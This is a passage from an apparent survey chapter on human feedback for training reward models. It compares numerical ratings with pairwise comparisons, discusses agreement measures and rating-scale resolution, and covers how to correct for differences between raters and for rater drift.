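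They trained several reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two answers the higher score. One version used the strength of each preference as a weight $m$ of 1, 2 or 3 in the usual loss:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}) ,$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference in predicted rewards into a probability.

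| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

On RewardBench, regression models scored 1.5 points higher than preference models trained only on which answer was better, but only 0.3 points higher than those also trained on how much better it was. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. Regression did well even though RewardBench tests only which answer is better, which preference models learn directly.

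The combination did best, probably because each kind of judgement adds information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point scale had hidden these differences, which may also explain why early attempts to convert the ratings into preferences gave disappointing results. Liu and colleagues and Ji and Chen had success with similar conversions, but their scales were finer, so fewer pairs would have tied.

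The two kinds of reward model also score answers on different scales. A regression model's predictions mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best preference-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that order alone is fundamentally limiting and that developers should collect cardinal feedback, meaning judgements of how much better an answer is. Suppose model X gives better answers than model Y to two questions, by 1 point each, and Y gives a better answer to a third, by 5 points. X wins two of the three comparisons, but Y's answers are worth 3 points more in total. In the experiments, training on cardinal feedback produced models that people preferred and that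 scored higher on preference benchmarks. In future, researchers might infer how strongly people prefer an answer from what they would pay for it out of a fixed budget, or from their choices between lotteries, without asking for a number on an arbitrary scale.

### Scores and comparisons as errors grow

Critics of scores often assume that mistakes do more damage to scores than to comparisons. Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 segments or groups of similar steps for each kind. They fitted ratings from 1 to 10 by squared error and used the standard preference formula for comparisons. To simulate mistakes in ratings, they added random errors to them. For comparisons, they added errors to the underlying rewards, which reversed some of the preferences, mostly in pairs of similar quality.

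Without errors, other kinds of feedback matched or outperformed comparisons in many environments. As errors increased, the reward models learned from ratings and from comparisons both became noticeably less accurate, so the results do not support the idea that comparisons are always more robust.

The feedback most robust to errors was also numerical. In this "descriptive" feedback, the simulated teacher scores a group of similar states and actions instead of a segment, and the program again fits the scores by regression. This seems to work better because the teacher scores a type of step directly, so the program doesn't have to infer how much each of 50 steps contributed to a single score. However, people might find such groups hard to judge.

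The simulation favored ratings because its levels were evenly spaced and because its errors were random and largely averaged out over thousands of segments. When a person becomes stricter over time, the resulting errors do not average out. The accuracy of a reward model was also a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. Some agents performed well with reward models that barely resembled the true reward, while others did poorly with accurate ones.

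### When the extra resolution helps

How much a fine scale adds depends on how precise the rater is. El Asri and colleagues treat rounding as one more random error, with a variance of 1/12 when scores are whole numbers. For levels that are $w$ points apart, the variance is $w^2/12$. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the total variance, so we can estimate how many extra runs would make up for a coarser scale. The table gives these estimates for a quality range of 10 points.

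| Scale | Rater's typical error: 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels | 33% more runs | 8% | 2% |
| 5 levels | 133% | 33% | 8% |
| 3 levels | 370% | 93% | 23% |

These figures are rough, because rounding does not behave like random error when most runs fall into one or two classes. But they show that a scale much finer than the rater's error adds little. The slider users' error of 0.35 corresponds to 1.75 points on a 10-point range, so even with five levels they would have needed only about 11% more answers.

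Regression on scores is worth trying when one careful person rates everything, the runs are easy to tell apart, and the robot has to make trade-offs that depend on how much better one result is than another. It also has an advantage over learning from rankings when someone needs to know whether a result is good enough, since a ranking alone cannot show that.

An order-only loss is safer when the scores come from several people with different standards, or when one person's standard may have shifted. Even then, the program should compare only scores from the same person and period. Weighting pairs by the size of the gap, as Liu and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise if large gaps are more reliable than small ones but their exact size means little.

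A ranking can also settle a trade-off if the person sees the right runs. The three scores for the cleaning robot left it unclear whether the robot should mop or dust two shelves, and the answer depended on how the person spaced the scores. Asking the person which of those two options is better would answer the question without a numerical scale.

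## How consistently people rate on coarse and fine scales

A fine scale is only useful if people can use it reliably. How reliable their ratings look depends heavily on how researchers measure agreement. Some measures make a coarse scale look more reliable than a fine one even when the judgements behind them are equally good.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a person rates four clips of a robot from 1 to 5, and rates them again a week later.

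| Clip | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

Two of the four ratings match, so exact agreement is 50%. This figure treats a 5 that becomes a 4 as no better than a 5 that becomes a 1, and it includes matches that happen by luck. Krippendorff's alpha deals with both problems:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} .$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same clip, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between two ratings, $D_o$ is 0.5 and $D_e$ is about 4.57 for these ratings, so alpha is 0.89. If every mismatch counts the same, however large, alpha is 0.42.

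Now suppose a researcher merges levels 1 and 2 into "bad" and levels 3 to 5 into "good". The person's judgement is the same, but only clip B still gets two different labels, so exact agreement rises from 50% to 75%. Alpha falls from 0.89 to 0.53, because the labels no longer show how different the clips are.

Weighted kappa also compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement, the amount expected if each rater assigned their usual mix of ratings at random. With quadratic weights, a mismatch of two levels counts four times as much as a mismatch of one.

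The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. A researcher can calculate it for one rater or for the average of $k$ raters, and the second figure is always higher if there is any agreement at all:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1} .$$

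If one rater has an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the average of ten raters has one of 0.71.

Alpha, kappa and the intraclass correlation all depend on the items as well as the raters. A careful person who rates 20 almost identical runs will get a low value, because there is little real difference to detect. Values from different sets of items are therefore hard to compare.

### Rounding and noise

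A simple model shows how the number of levels affects ratings when judgement stays the same. A person forms an impression of quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.15 and so a variance of 0.0225. The person then picks one of $n$ equally wide levels, and the program treats the rating as the midpoint of that level. As before, rounding adds a variance of about one twelfth of the squared width of a level, here $1/(12n^2)$:

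$$\text{total error} \approx 0.0225 + \frac{1}{12n^2} .$$

The table's last column gives the chance that the person chooses the same level twice, assuming quality is spread evenly over the scale.

| Levels | Added by rounding | Total error | Same rating twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.043 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.026 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.023 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0225 | 6% |

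Two sets of ratings of the same items match exactly much less often as the scale gets finer, although the ratings become slightly more accurate. But the correlation between the two sets rises, from about 0.66 with two levels to about 0.80 with 100.

The formula assumes that rounding errors are unrelated to the person's own errors, which is a poor assumption for very coarse scales. With two levels, an error in the person's impression changes the rating only if it crosses the single boundary, and an exact calculation gives a total of about 0.032 instead of 0.043. The formula also assumes that the levels are equally wide and that the person's impressions are equally noisy on every scale. If hesitating between 100 options raised the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.17, the total would be 0.029, worse than with five levels. The total leaves out any extra time or effort that a fine scale takes.

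When several people rate the same item, their errors can make up for a coarse scale. In the model, 75% of raters would call a run of quality 0.6 "good", and 91% would call a run of quality 0.7 "good". The share of "good" ratings therefore distinguishes two runs that a single rater would usually put in the same class. It does not distinguish runs of quality 0.9 and 1, since nearly everyone calls both "good".

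### Two buttons or eleven numbers for the same robot

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that people usually give non-optimal reward signals when they use numbers. Yu and colleagues tested this claim with 90 online workers. Half rated a robot arm's actions as "good" or "bad", and half rated them from 0 to 10. This study is the most direct test of coarse against fine ratings of an agent's behaviour.

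The robot had to move its gripper to a green button and press it. Each action moved the gripper about 4 to 5 centimetres in one of five directions. The researchers recorded a partly trained agent in three successful and three failed attempts, cut the recordings into 100 clips, and showed workers the whole series twice without telling them it repeated. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. The numerical scale had no negative numbers, because a minus sign would have shown workers where "bad" ends and "good" begins, giving the numerical scores an unfair advantage.

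The table shows how often workers gave a clip the same rating both times. The last two columns are calculated for comparison, one by assuming that workers chose among the options at random with equal probability, and the other by applying the noise model above to two and eleven levels.

| Feedback | Observed | Random choice | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% | 83% |
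| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 24% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% | 55% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% | 78% |

Binary ratings were far more consistent than numerical scores when only exact matches counted, and still significantly more consistent when numerical scores one point apart also counted as matches. The gap disappeared when scores could differ by two points.

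Workers are more likely to match by chance with two buttons than with a two-point margin on the number scale. Pressing the buttons at random would produce a match half the time, while the margin accepts up to five of the eleven possible answers. This comparison is approximate, because chance agreement on the number scale would be higher than the table suggests if workers used only a few of the numbers.

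The noise model comes close to all three figures for the number scale, which suggests that the low rate of exact matches reflects the number of options more than poor judgement. The model's close fit could be partly luck, because it assumes that clip quality is spread evenly over the scale, while in most clips the arm moved either towards the button or away from it.

The average rating also shifted by more than 5% of the scale between the two halves for 74 of the 90 workers, and it rose for 48 of them. The change in a worker's ratings was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 who used numbers and 15 of the 45 who used binary buttons. Numerical ratings may drift more, but a finer scale also makes a small drift easier to detect. On average, a worker's ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the other workers in the number group and 58% in the binary group, but a finer scale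 also makes small differences between workers easier to detect.

Consistent ratings can still be useless for learning, so Yu and colleagues compared the ratings with the quantities that three learning methods estimate: action values for TAMER, advantages for COACH, and the ranking of the available actions for policy shaping, the approach behind Advise. They calculated these quantities from the task's own rewards. Numerical and binary ratings did not differ significantly in how well they correlated with any of the three. A study with 45 people in each group could have missed a small difference, but the result does not support the view that numerical ratings are the worse signal.

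### Correcting the numbers before training

Yu and colleagues also propose a correction called STEADY, which sorts each person's numerical ratings into a positive and a negative group before the agent learns from them. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average, then puts each later rating in whichever group leaves the two groups farther apart. The distance between the groups is how far, on average, the ratings in one would have to move to match the other.

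Suppose a worker's negative group contains ratings of 2 and 3, and the positive group contains 8 and 9. A new rating of 7 would leave the groups' averages 5.5 apart if it joined the positive group and 4.5 apart if it joined the negative one. STEADY assigns the rating to the group that gives the larger gap, so this 7 is positive. If another worker's negative group contains 5 and 6, and the positive group contains 9 and 10, the gap would be about 3.2 with the 7 in the positive group and 3.5 with it in the negative one, so the same rating is negative.

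The program then gives each rating a weight, which is above 1 if the rating is more extreme than its group's average and below 1 if it is on the side nearer the other group. The program also swaps ratings that could plausibly belong to either group, to reduce the overlap. The agent receives the weight with a plus or minus sign.

To test STEADY, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's ratings and ran every agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY did significantly better than those trained with any of the other four methods.

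| Training signal | Average return below STEADY |
|---|---|
| Binary labels | 4.22 |
| Numbers, minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Numbers, positive if above 5 | 4.99 |
| Numbers, positive if above the recent average | 6.07 |

These figures imply that uncorrected numbers did about 0.9 points worse than binary labels. A finer scale therefore did not help TAMER until the program had estimated what each worker's numbers meant. Simply cutting the scale at 5 barely improved performance. STEADY changes both where the cut falls and how much each rating counts, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Testing a version that used only STEADY's plus and minus signs would show whether the size of the ratings contributed anything.

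The study lasted about half an hour per worker and repeated each clip only once, so it provides little evidence of how consistent ratings are over weeks. Because the workers watched recordings, it also could not test how they would rate an agent that responded to them.

### Rating one translation or comparing two

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared a five-level scale with pairwise preferences and then trained a translation system on both. Each judgement covered a complete translated sentence, so it is more like a rating of a whole trajectory than of a single action.

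The study used 800 machine translations, two for each of 400 sentences from German talks. Sixteen students who knew the source and target languages rated the translations one at a time from "very bad" to "very good". Another 14 saw the two translations of each sentence together and chose the better one or indicated no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

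| Agreement | Five levels | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Within one rater, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, scores standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters, standardised) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

People agreed with themselves somewhat more when comparing than when rating, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between raters was almost the same for both methods until Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This removed the effect of lenient and harsh raters and gave the five-level scale a small advantage. The comparison is not exact because they calculated alpha from squared differences for the ratings and from order for the preferences. The figures in the last row come from very few people, whom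 the researchers selected for their consistency.

The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Raters struggled to weigh different types of error against each other, while those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad.

The reward model trained on ratings did better than the one trained on preferences. Kreutzer and colleagues tested both on 1,314 new translations by checking whether the rewards fell as the number of corrections a translation needed rose. The rank correlation was weak for both models, at −0.22 for the ratings model and −0.13 for the preference model. The researchers then used each model to train the translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the preference model.

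The model trained on ratings also did better than the one trained on comparisons, 28.2 against 27.8, when a program generated the feedback by checking translations against a human reference, so the greater reliability of human ratings cannot fully explain its advantage. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more information, since the same translations provide 800 scores but only 400 comparisons, and each score also includes a magnitude.

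A large number of ratings does not guarantee success. Members of the same team had earlier trained a translation system using 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of a shopping site. The results were disappointing, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable. In the later study, raters who knew both languages gave about a thousand judgements each, which was enough for a modest improvement.

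### Gestures on a screen

Comparing had a clearer advantage over rating in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021), a study in which 100 online participants judged how human-like an animated speaker's gestures were. Each participant rated clips on five labelled levels and chose between pairs of the same clips, with "equal" as a third option.

| Measure | Five levels | Pairwise |
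|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, average of 12 people | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa, one person | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The two rows describe much the same agreement, although the first looks respectable and the second looks poor. By the formula above, an intraclass correlation of 0.62 for an average of 12 people corresponds to about 0.12 for a single person, and 0.77 corresponds to about 0.22. These single-person values are close to the kappas.

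The intraclass correlation treats answers as continuous, but answers to three-option comparisons are not continuous. It also measures whether people give the same ratings, not just whether they put items in the same order, so a participant who is stricter than the rest lowers it on the five-level scale. When people compare two items, this strictness mostly cancels out.

Participants took 25 seconds to compare a pair of clips and 31 seconds to rate both, though they could play both videos at once only when comparing. The ratings showed how good each clip was as well as which was better. Wolfert and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly preferable and recommend ratings when a study has to compare more than three systems.

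In three pairs of experiments on computer-generated texts, Belz and Kow (2010) also found that people agreed more with themselves and with each other when they said which of two texts was better, and by how much, than when they rated each text separately.

These gesture and text results are reasonable evidence about how people rate clips of robot motion, because people also judge those by eye and with no agreed standard. They are weaker evidence about ratings of tasks such as pressing a button, where anyone can see whether the robot succeeded.

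### Stars, free numbers and pairs

In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) asked 600 online workers to judge ten famous paintings with one to five stars, on a fine scale that allowed any positive whole number, and by choosing between the paintings in all 45 possible pairs. They turned each set of answers into a ranking, then asked the workers which ranking best matched their taste, without saying which method had produced each one.

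Excluding ties, the ranking from pairs won 243 times, compared with 107 for stars and 98 for free numbers. A method was more likely to win if the worker had used it last, but pairs won most often regardless of the order in which the methods were presented.

A five-star scale cannot fully rank ten paintings, since at least five pairs must tie. Numbers that workers choose freely allow a complete ranking, but they did no better than stars and took the longest per answer. The finer scale didn't help workers who had no fixed idea of what a number meant. Many said they found it hard to choose a scale and had to remember all their earlier numbers.

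Pairwise comparisons did well partly because each worker gave 45 of them but only ten ratings of each other kind. The study also asked about taste, on which the worker is the only authority. When people rank an agent's runs, they may be happy with the ranking and still be wrong about which run was better. However, the difficulty of rating with numbers that have no fixed range probably applies to rating agents too, which is a reason to give a numerical scale fixed ends.

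### Sliders for answers read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how many people it takes to get reliable ratings on a very fine scale. Their 94 participants rated pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number. One group read the answers and the other heard them in a synthetic voice. Each answer received about nine ratings.

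| Intraclass correlation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The differences between text and audio were not significant. For text, a value of 0.24 means that errors and differences between raters produced about three times as much variation as the answers themselves. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability requires three or four raters and good reliability about nine. These ratings are much noisier than those in the model earlier in this section, where a single rater's value would be about 0.8. The model matched how consistently each worker judged a simple robot task, whereas this study measures how closely different people agree about which answers are good.

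At the end of each trial, the participants also chose the answer they preferred or a tie. For text, alpha was 0.23 for the slider ratings, 0.22 for these choices when a tie counted as halfway between the two answers, and 0.03 when every mismatch counted the same. The 0.03 is misleading as a measure of agreement because the labels recorded whether the preferred answer came first or second. The order varied, so two people who preferred the same answer could receive opposite labels. The study therefore does not show that sliders are more reliable than choices.

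A gap between two slider ratings has no fixed meaning. When participants chose one answer as better, their two ratings differed by an average of 42 points for text but 28 for audio. Treating every gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard many more real preferences for audio than for text. Participants also favoured whichever answer came second, which matters when people watch an agent's runs one after another.

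Ratings from AI models helped predict where people would disagree. When the models gave two answers very different ratings, human raters agreed more with each other. Broukhim and colleagues suggest collecting three human ratings per pair of answers but only two for pairs like these, which would cut the cost of rating them by a third.

### How many levels people can use

Psychologists have studied the number of levels in rating scales for a century. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people identified tones, tastes or lengths that differed in only one respect. As the experimenters added tones, listeners made more mistakes, and the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart. The limit averaged about 6.5 categories across many kinds of stimulus and ranged from 3 to 15.

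In one of these experiments, Hake and Garner tested a fine scale by asking people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could choose only among the positions the experimenters used. Both kinds of answer carried the same amount of information, about 3.25 bits, which is enough to distinguish nine or ten positions.

Miller stressed that the limit of about seven applies to stimuli that vary along one dimension. People could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, and they recognise hundreds of faces. A robot's runs can differ in speed, smoothness, safety and success, so people may be able to tell apart many more than seven. But a single rating has to combine all these differences, and the experiments do not show how precisely people can do that. The experimental tasks also had correct answers, which ratings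 of quality often lack. Seven is therefore a rough guide to how many levels people can distinguish along one dimension, and it does not settle how many points a rating scale should have.

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited on five qualities, such as promptness and cleanliness. Each person did this on 11 scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the questionnaire. Participants also rated the scales themselves from 0 to 100.

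| Levels | Correlation between first and second time | "Quick to use" | "Allowed you to express your feelings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 71 | 79 |

In Preston and Colman's study, scales with 6 to 10 levels were significantly more reliable than the two-level scale, and the 101-level scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. In the robot study, two options gave the most consistent ratings. The results may differ because Preston and Colman used a correlation, while Yu and colleagues counted matches. In the noise model, a correlation can improve while exact matches become rarer. The model does not explain the decline at 101 levels, so very fine scales may introduce some extra error.

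Other research supports a similar range. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) recommends between four and seven levels and warns that people may make new errors if they cannot tell the options apart. Wolfert and colleagues cite an experiment by Simms and colleagues in which personality questionnaires lost precision with four or fewer options and generally gained none beyond six.

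These results apply only partly to rating agents. Questionnaire respondents answer several questions about something they already know and can take time over each, while a trainer may have to rate an unfamiliar movement every few seconds. The shops and restaurants also varied widely in quality, which raises correlations, whereas a half-trained agent's runs may all be poor. The general pattern of large gains from the first few levels and small gains after that is more likely to hold for agents than any exact number. It fits White and colleagues' small experiment, in which agents trained on three to seven classes did best, but that experiment had only one rater and so cannot confirm the pattern.

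*Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared a scale of seven labelled levels with an unmarked slider, which lets people rate without choosing a number. Different groups of people used the two scales to rate the same computer-generated weather forecasts and image descriptions. The average scores for each text-generating system were almost the same on both scales, with correlations of about 0.95, and neither scale consistently produced better agreement between raters. Slider ratings showed 73 significant differences between systems, only slightly more than the 69 found with the seven levels.

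For image descriptions, the researchers could also compare the ratings with performance, because other people had tried to pick out the right image from each description. Average clarity ratings predicted those people's accuracy about equally well on both scales, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. But individual ratings contained a lot of error, which averaging reduces. When the same people rated the same texts again, their ratings correlated at only 0.59 to 0.70. This error matters more for training an agent, because a reward model has to learn from individual ratings of runs that usually only one person has judged.

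The raters in Belz and Kow strongly preferred the slider because they did not have to choose between two levels when their judgement fell in the middle. Someone who trains an agent for hours might also prefer it, or might tire of placing a pointer every time. Rating the texts took between 15 minutes and an hour, which is too short to show how people would feel after longer use.

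## Whether the same rating means the same thing

Two raters can each be consistent and still mean different things by a 7, as Ana and Ben did with the cleaning robot. Suppose raters A and B score four runs of a robot out of ten. The table shows each run's true quality, both raters' scores, and the resulting labels if every score above 5 counts as "good".

| Run | Quality | A's score | B's score | A's label | B's label |
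|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 7 | Bad | Good |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 7.5 | Bad | Good |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | Good | Good |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.5 | Good | Good |

Both raters put the runs in the right order. If both score every run, the averages (4.5, 5.75, 7 and 8.25) are in the right order too. But raters who share the work usually rate different runs, and then the pooled scores can be in the wrong order. If B rates run 1 and A rates run 3, the scores are 7 and 6, and a reward model trained on them learns to score run 1, the worst of the four, above run 3.

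Splitting the scale into "good" and "bad" at 5 does not fix this. Runs 1 and 3 are now both "good", so they are tied instead of reversed. But if B rates run 1 and A rates run 2, the worse run is "good" and the better one is "bad", so the order is wrong again.

The coarse scale makes the problem harder to see, because A and B give the same label to two of the four runs even though their scores never match. It also loses B's ranking of the four runs, which a program would need to correct the problem. Using a separate cut for each rater would work. With B's cut at 7.75, both raters would call runs 1 and 2 bad and runs 3 and 4 good, but someone has to find out where B's cut belongs.

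### How far apart experts can be

Trained raters also differ this much. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Some experts were more lenient than others, with average scores that ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. They also differed in how much of the scale they used, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

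The experts worked in three panels of five, and each panel rated a different set of 50 paintings. Some of the spread may come from differences between the sets, although the researchers gave every panel a mix of good, medium and poor paintings. The experts also had written descriptions of all five levels and could look at reference paintings throughout. Nobody rated without these aids, so the study does not show how much they narrowed the spread.

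### A standard that rises with the agent

One person's ratings can also change meaning during training. In the virtual dog experiment described earlier, people who had just watched a bad dog praised a step, while those who had watched a better dog punished the same step. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* also notes that trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on. They may have come to expect more from the agent, or they may have been tired.

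Suppose a rater scores each run as 5 + 10 × (quality − the agent's recent average quality). Early in training, when the average is 0.2, a run of quality 0.4 gets a 7. Later, when the average is 0.7, a run of quality 0.6 gets a 4. A reward model trained on both scores will push the agent back towards its earlier, worse behaviour.

Whether a rater's rising standard counts as an error depends on the learning method. It suits COACH, which is designed for feedback relative to the current policy. A reward model trained on old and new ratings together needs a fixed standard. Standardising the ratings within each period would not provide one, because it would give early and late runs the same average and so remove the agent's progress from the data.

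A better check is to occasionally show the rater the same recorded run among the new ones. If it got a 6 at the start and gets a 4 now, the program can add 2 to the other ratings from the same period. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, describe a similar practice in essay marking, where graders occasionally receive calibration essays and are told when they deviate. They consider it effective for full-time graders whose pool of essays changes slowly. A learning agent can change within minutes, so the checks would have to be frequent. Adding 2 to every rating also assumes that the rater has become equally strict about good and bad runs, and confirming that would require several reference runs of different quality.

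### The runs seen just before

The order in which people see things affects how they judge them, even when the overall quality of the set stays the same. Wang and Pananjady cite a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average.

Their review of the psychology literature lists some effects of earlier items that raise the next rating and others that lower it. After an excellent performance, a judge may notice how much worse the next one is (contrast) or how similar it is (assimilation). Interviewers who have graded several candidates generously may grade the next one harshly to compensate. A program therefore cannot correct for the previous item with a fixed rule, such as subtracting a share of its score.

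Wang and Pananjady model a simpler effect, which is that people rate each item relative to those they have already seen:

$$y_t = x(t, r_t) + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $y_t$ is the score of the $t$-th item, $r_t$ is its rank among the first $t$ items, counted from the worst, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. The function $x$ increases with rank but can differ from one position to the next.

One version of this behaviour is rational. If the items arrive in random order and the rater wants to predict each one's place in the final ranking, the best guess is $r_t/(t+1)$ of the way from bottom to top. The first item always gets 0.5, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. This fits the observation that judges tend to avoid extreme scores early on. The table applies the formula to the four runs, with the last two in reverse order.

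| Position | Quality | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 0.60 |

The run of quality 0.4 outscores the run of quality 0.6, although the rater never misjudged anything. Given each run's position $t$, a program can correct this by multiplying each score by $t+1$, which recovers the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 3. It then builds the ranking by inserting one run at a time. The last run takes third place, which moves the 0.8 run up to fourth.

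The algorithm by Wang and Pananjady does much the same with noisy scores. In simulations and on data from online workers, it often ranked items better than the raw scores did. It needs a record of the order in which each rater saw the runs, which is easy to keep. But the formula for the best guess would not suit an improving agent, because its runs do not arrive in random order.

### Standardising each rater's scores

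The usual correction for differences between raters is to standardise each person's scores, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with the translation ratings. If we only subtract each rater's average, A's scores become −3, −1, 1 and 3, and B's become −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so run 1 as rated by B still scores higher than run 2 as rated by A. Also dividing by each rater's standard deviation gives both raters the same scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

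Standardising works here because A and B rated the same runs. When people rate different runs, those runs have to be comparable in quality, or standardising distorts the scores. Suppose two raters both use A's scale, and one rates runs 1 and 2 while the other rates runs 3 and 4. Their raw scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 are correct. Standardising turns each pair into −1 and 1, so run 2 wrongly scores higher than run 3.

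*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, the 2012 program chair of ICML, a large machine learning conference, as saying that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". One possible reason is that a reviewer who reads only a few papers may have a low average because the papers were weak. Assigning runs to raters at random makes their averages comparable, but only if each person rates enough runs.

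### Linking raters through shared runs

If A and B both rate some of the same runs, a program can use those ratings to convert between their scales. In runs 1 and 3, A's scores of 2 and 6 correspond to B's 7 and 8. If both scales are linear, A's score is four times B's score minus 26, which also gives the right values for runs 2 and 4. Two shared runs are enough here because neither rater made a mistake. With real ratings the conversion is unreliable, because a half-point mistake by B becomes a two-point error on A's scale.

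For coarse ratings, a program can use *RoboDemo*'s ordinal model with separate thresholds for each rater instead of one shared set:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ goes above level } m) = \sigma(r - \theta_{j,m}) .$$

Here $r$ is the predicted score of the run and $\theta_{j,m}$ is the score at which rater $j$ is as likely as not to choose a higher level. If B has a separate threshold, the program can learn that B calls all four runs good, and a "good" from B then hardly affects the reward model. This limits the error that B's labels introduce but cannot recover the differences between runs that B never recorded.

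The model also needs raters to have rated some of the same runs. If B has only ever said "good", B may be lenient or may have seen only good runs. Where raters share few runs, the program can start from a prior that most people's thresholds are similar, and adjust its estimate for each rater only as evidence accumulates. An unusual rater with few ratings will then look more typical than they are. RbRL's boundary matching and R4's changeable classes adapt to one person's habits, but neither establishes how one person's "good" relates to another's.

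### Written anchors and reference examples

Anchors are meant to prevent the differences rather than correct them afterwards. A written anchor needs a criterion that anyone can check, such as "The robot pressed the button without touching anything else". In the painting study, the top level for colour in one category required "highly personal color use", which two experts can easily interpret differently.

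A reference example shows the rater what a 3 looks like. Such examples can align different raters only if everyone sees the same ones, with scores that people have agreed on. Liu and colleagues' system shows each rater the runs they rated earlier and the scores they gave, which can make one person's ratings more consistent but would not align two people's. A rater who gave a similar run a 7 last time would see that score and give another 7, even if another rater would score it differently.

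### Keeping only each rater's order

A and B agree completely about which runs are better, so their differences in leniency and range don't affect a program that uses only the order within each person's ratings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists freedom from such biases, including those that change over time, as an advantage of asking people to compare.

The program can build one ranking only if each rater judges at least two runs and different raters' runs overlap. If A has rated only run 3 and B only run 1, there is no order to use.

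Two days after the experts finished their ratings, Zhao and colleagues had them compare 612 pairs of paintings in their category. The rankings from these comparisons agreed more closely with one another than the rankings from the ratings did, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement). The researchers also converted the ratings into preferences over the same 612 pairs, and agreement was still lower than for the direct comparisons.

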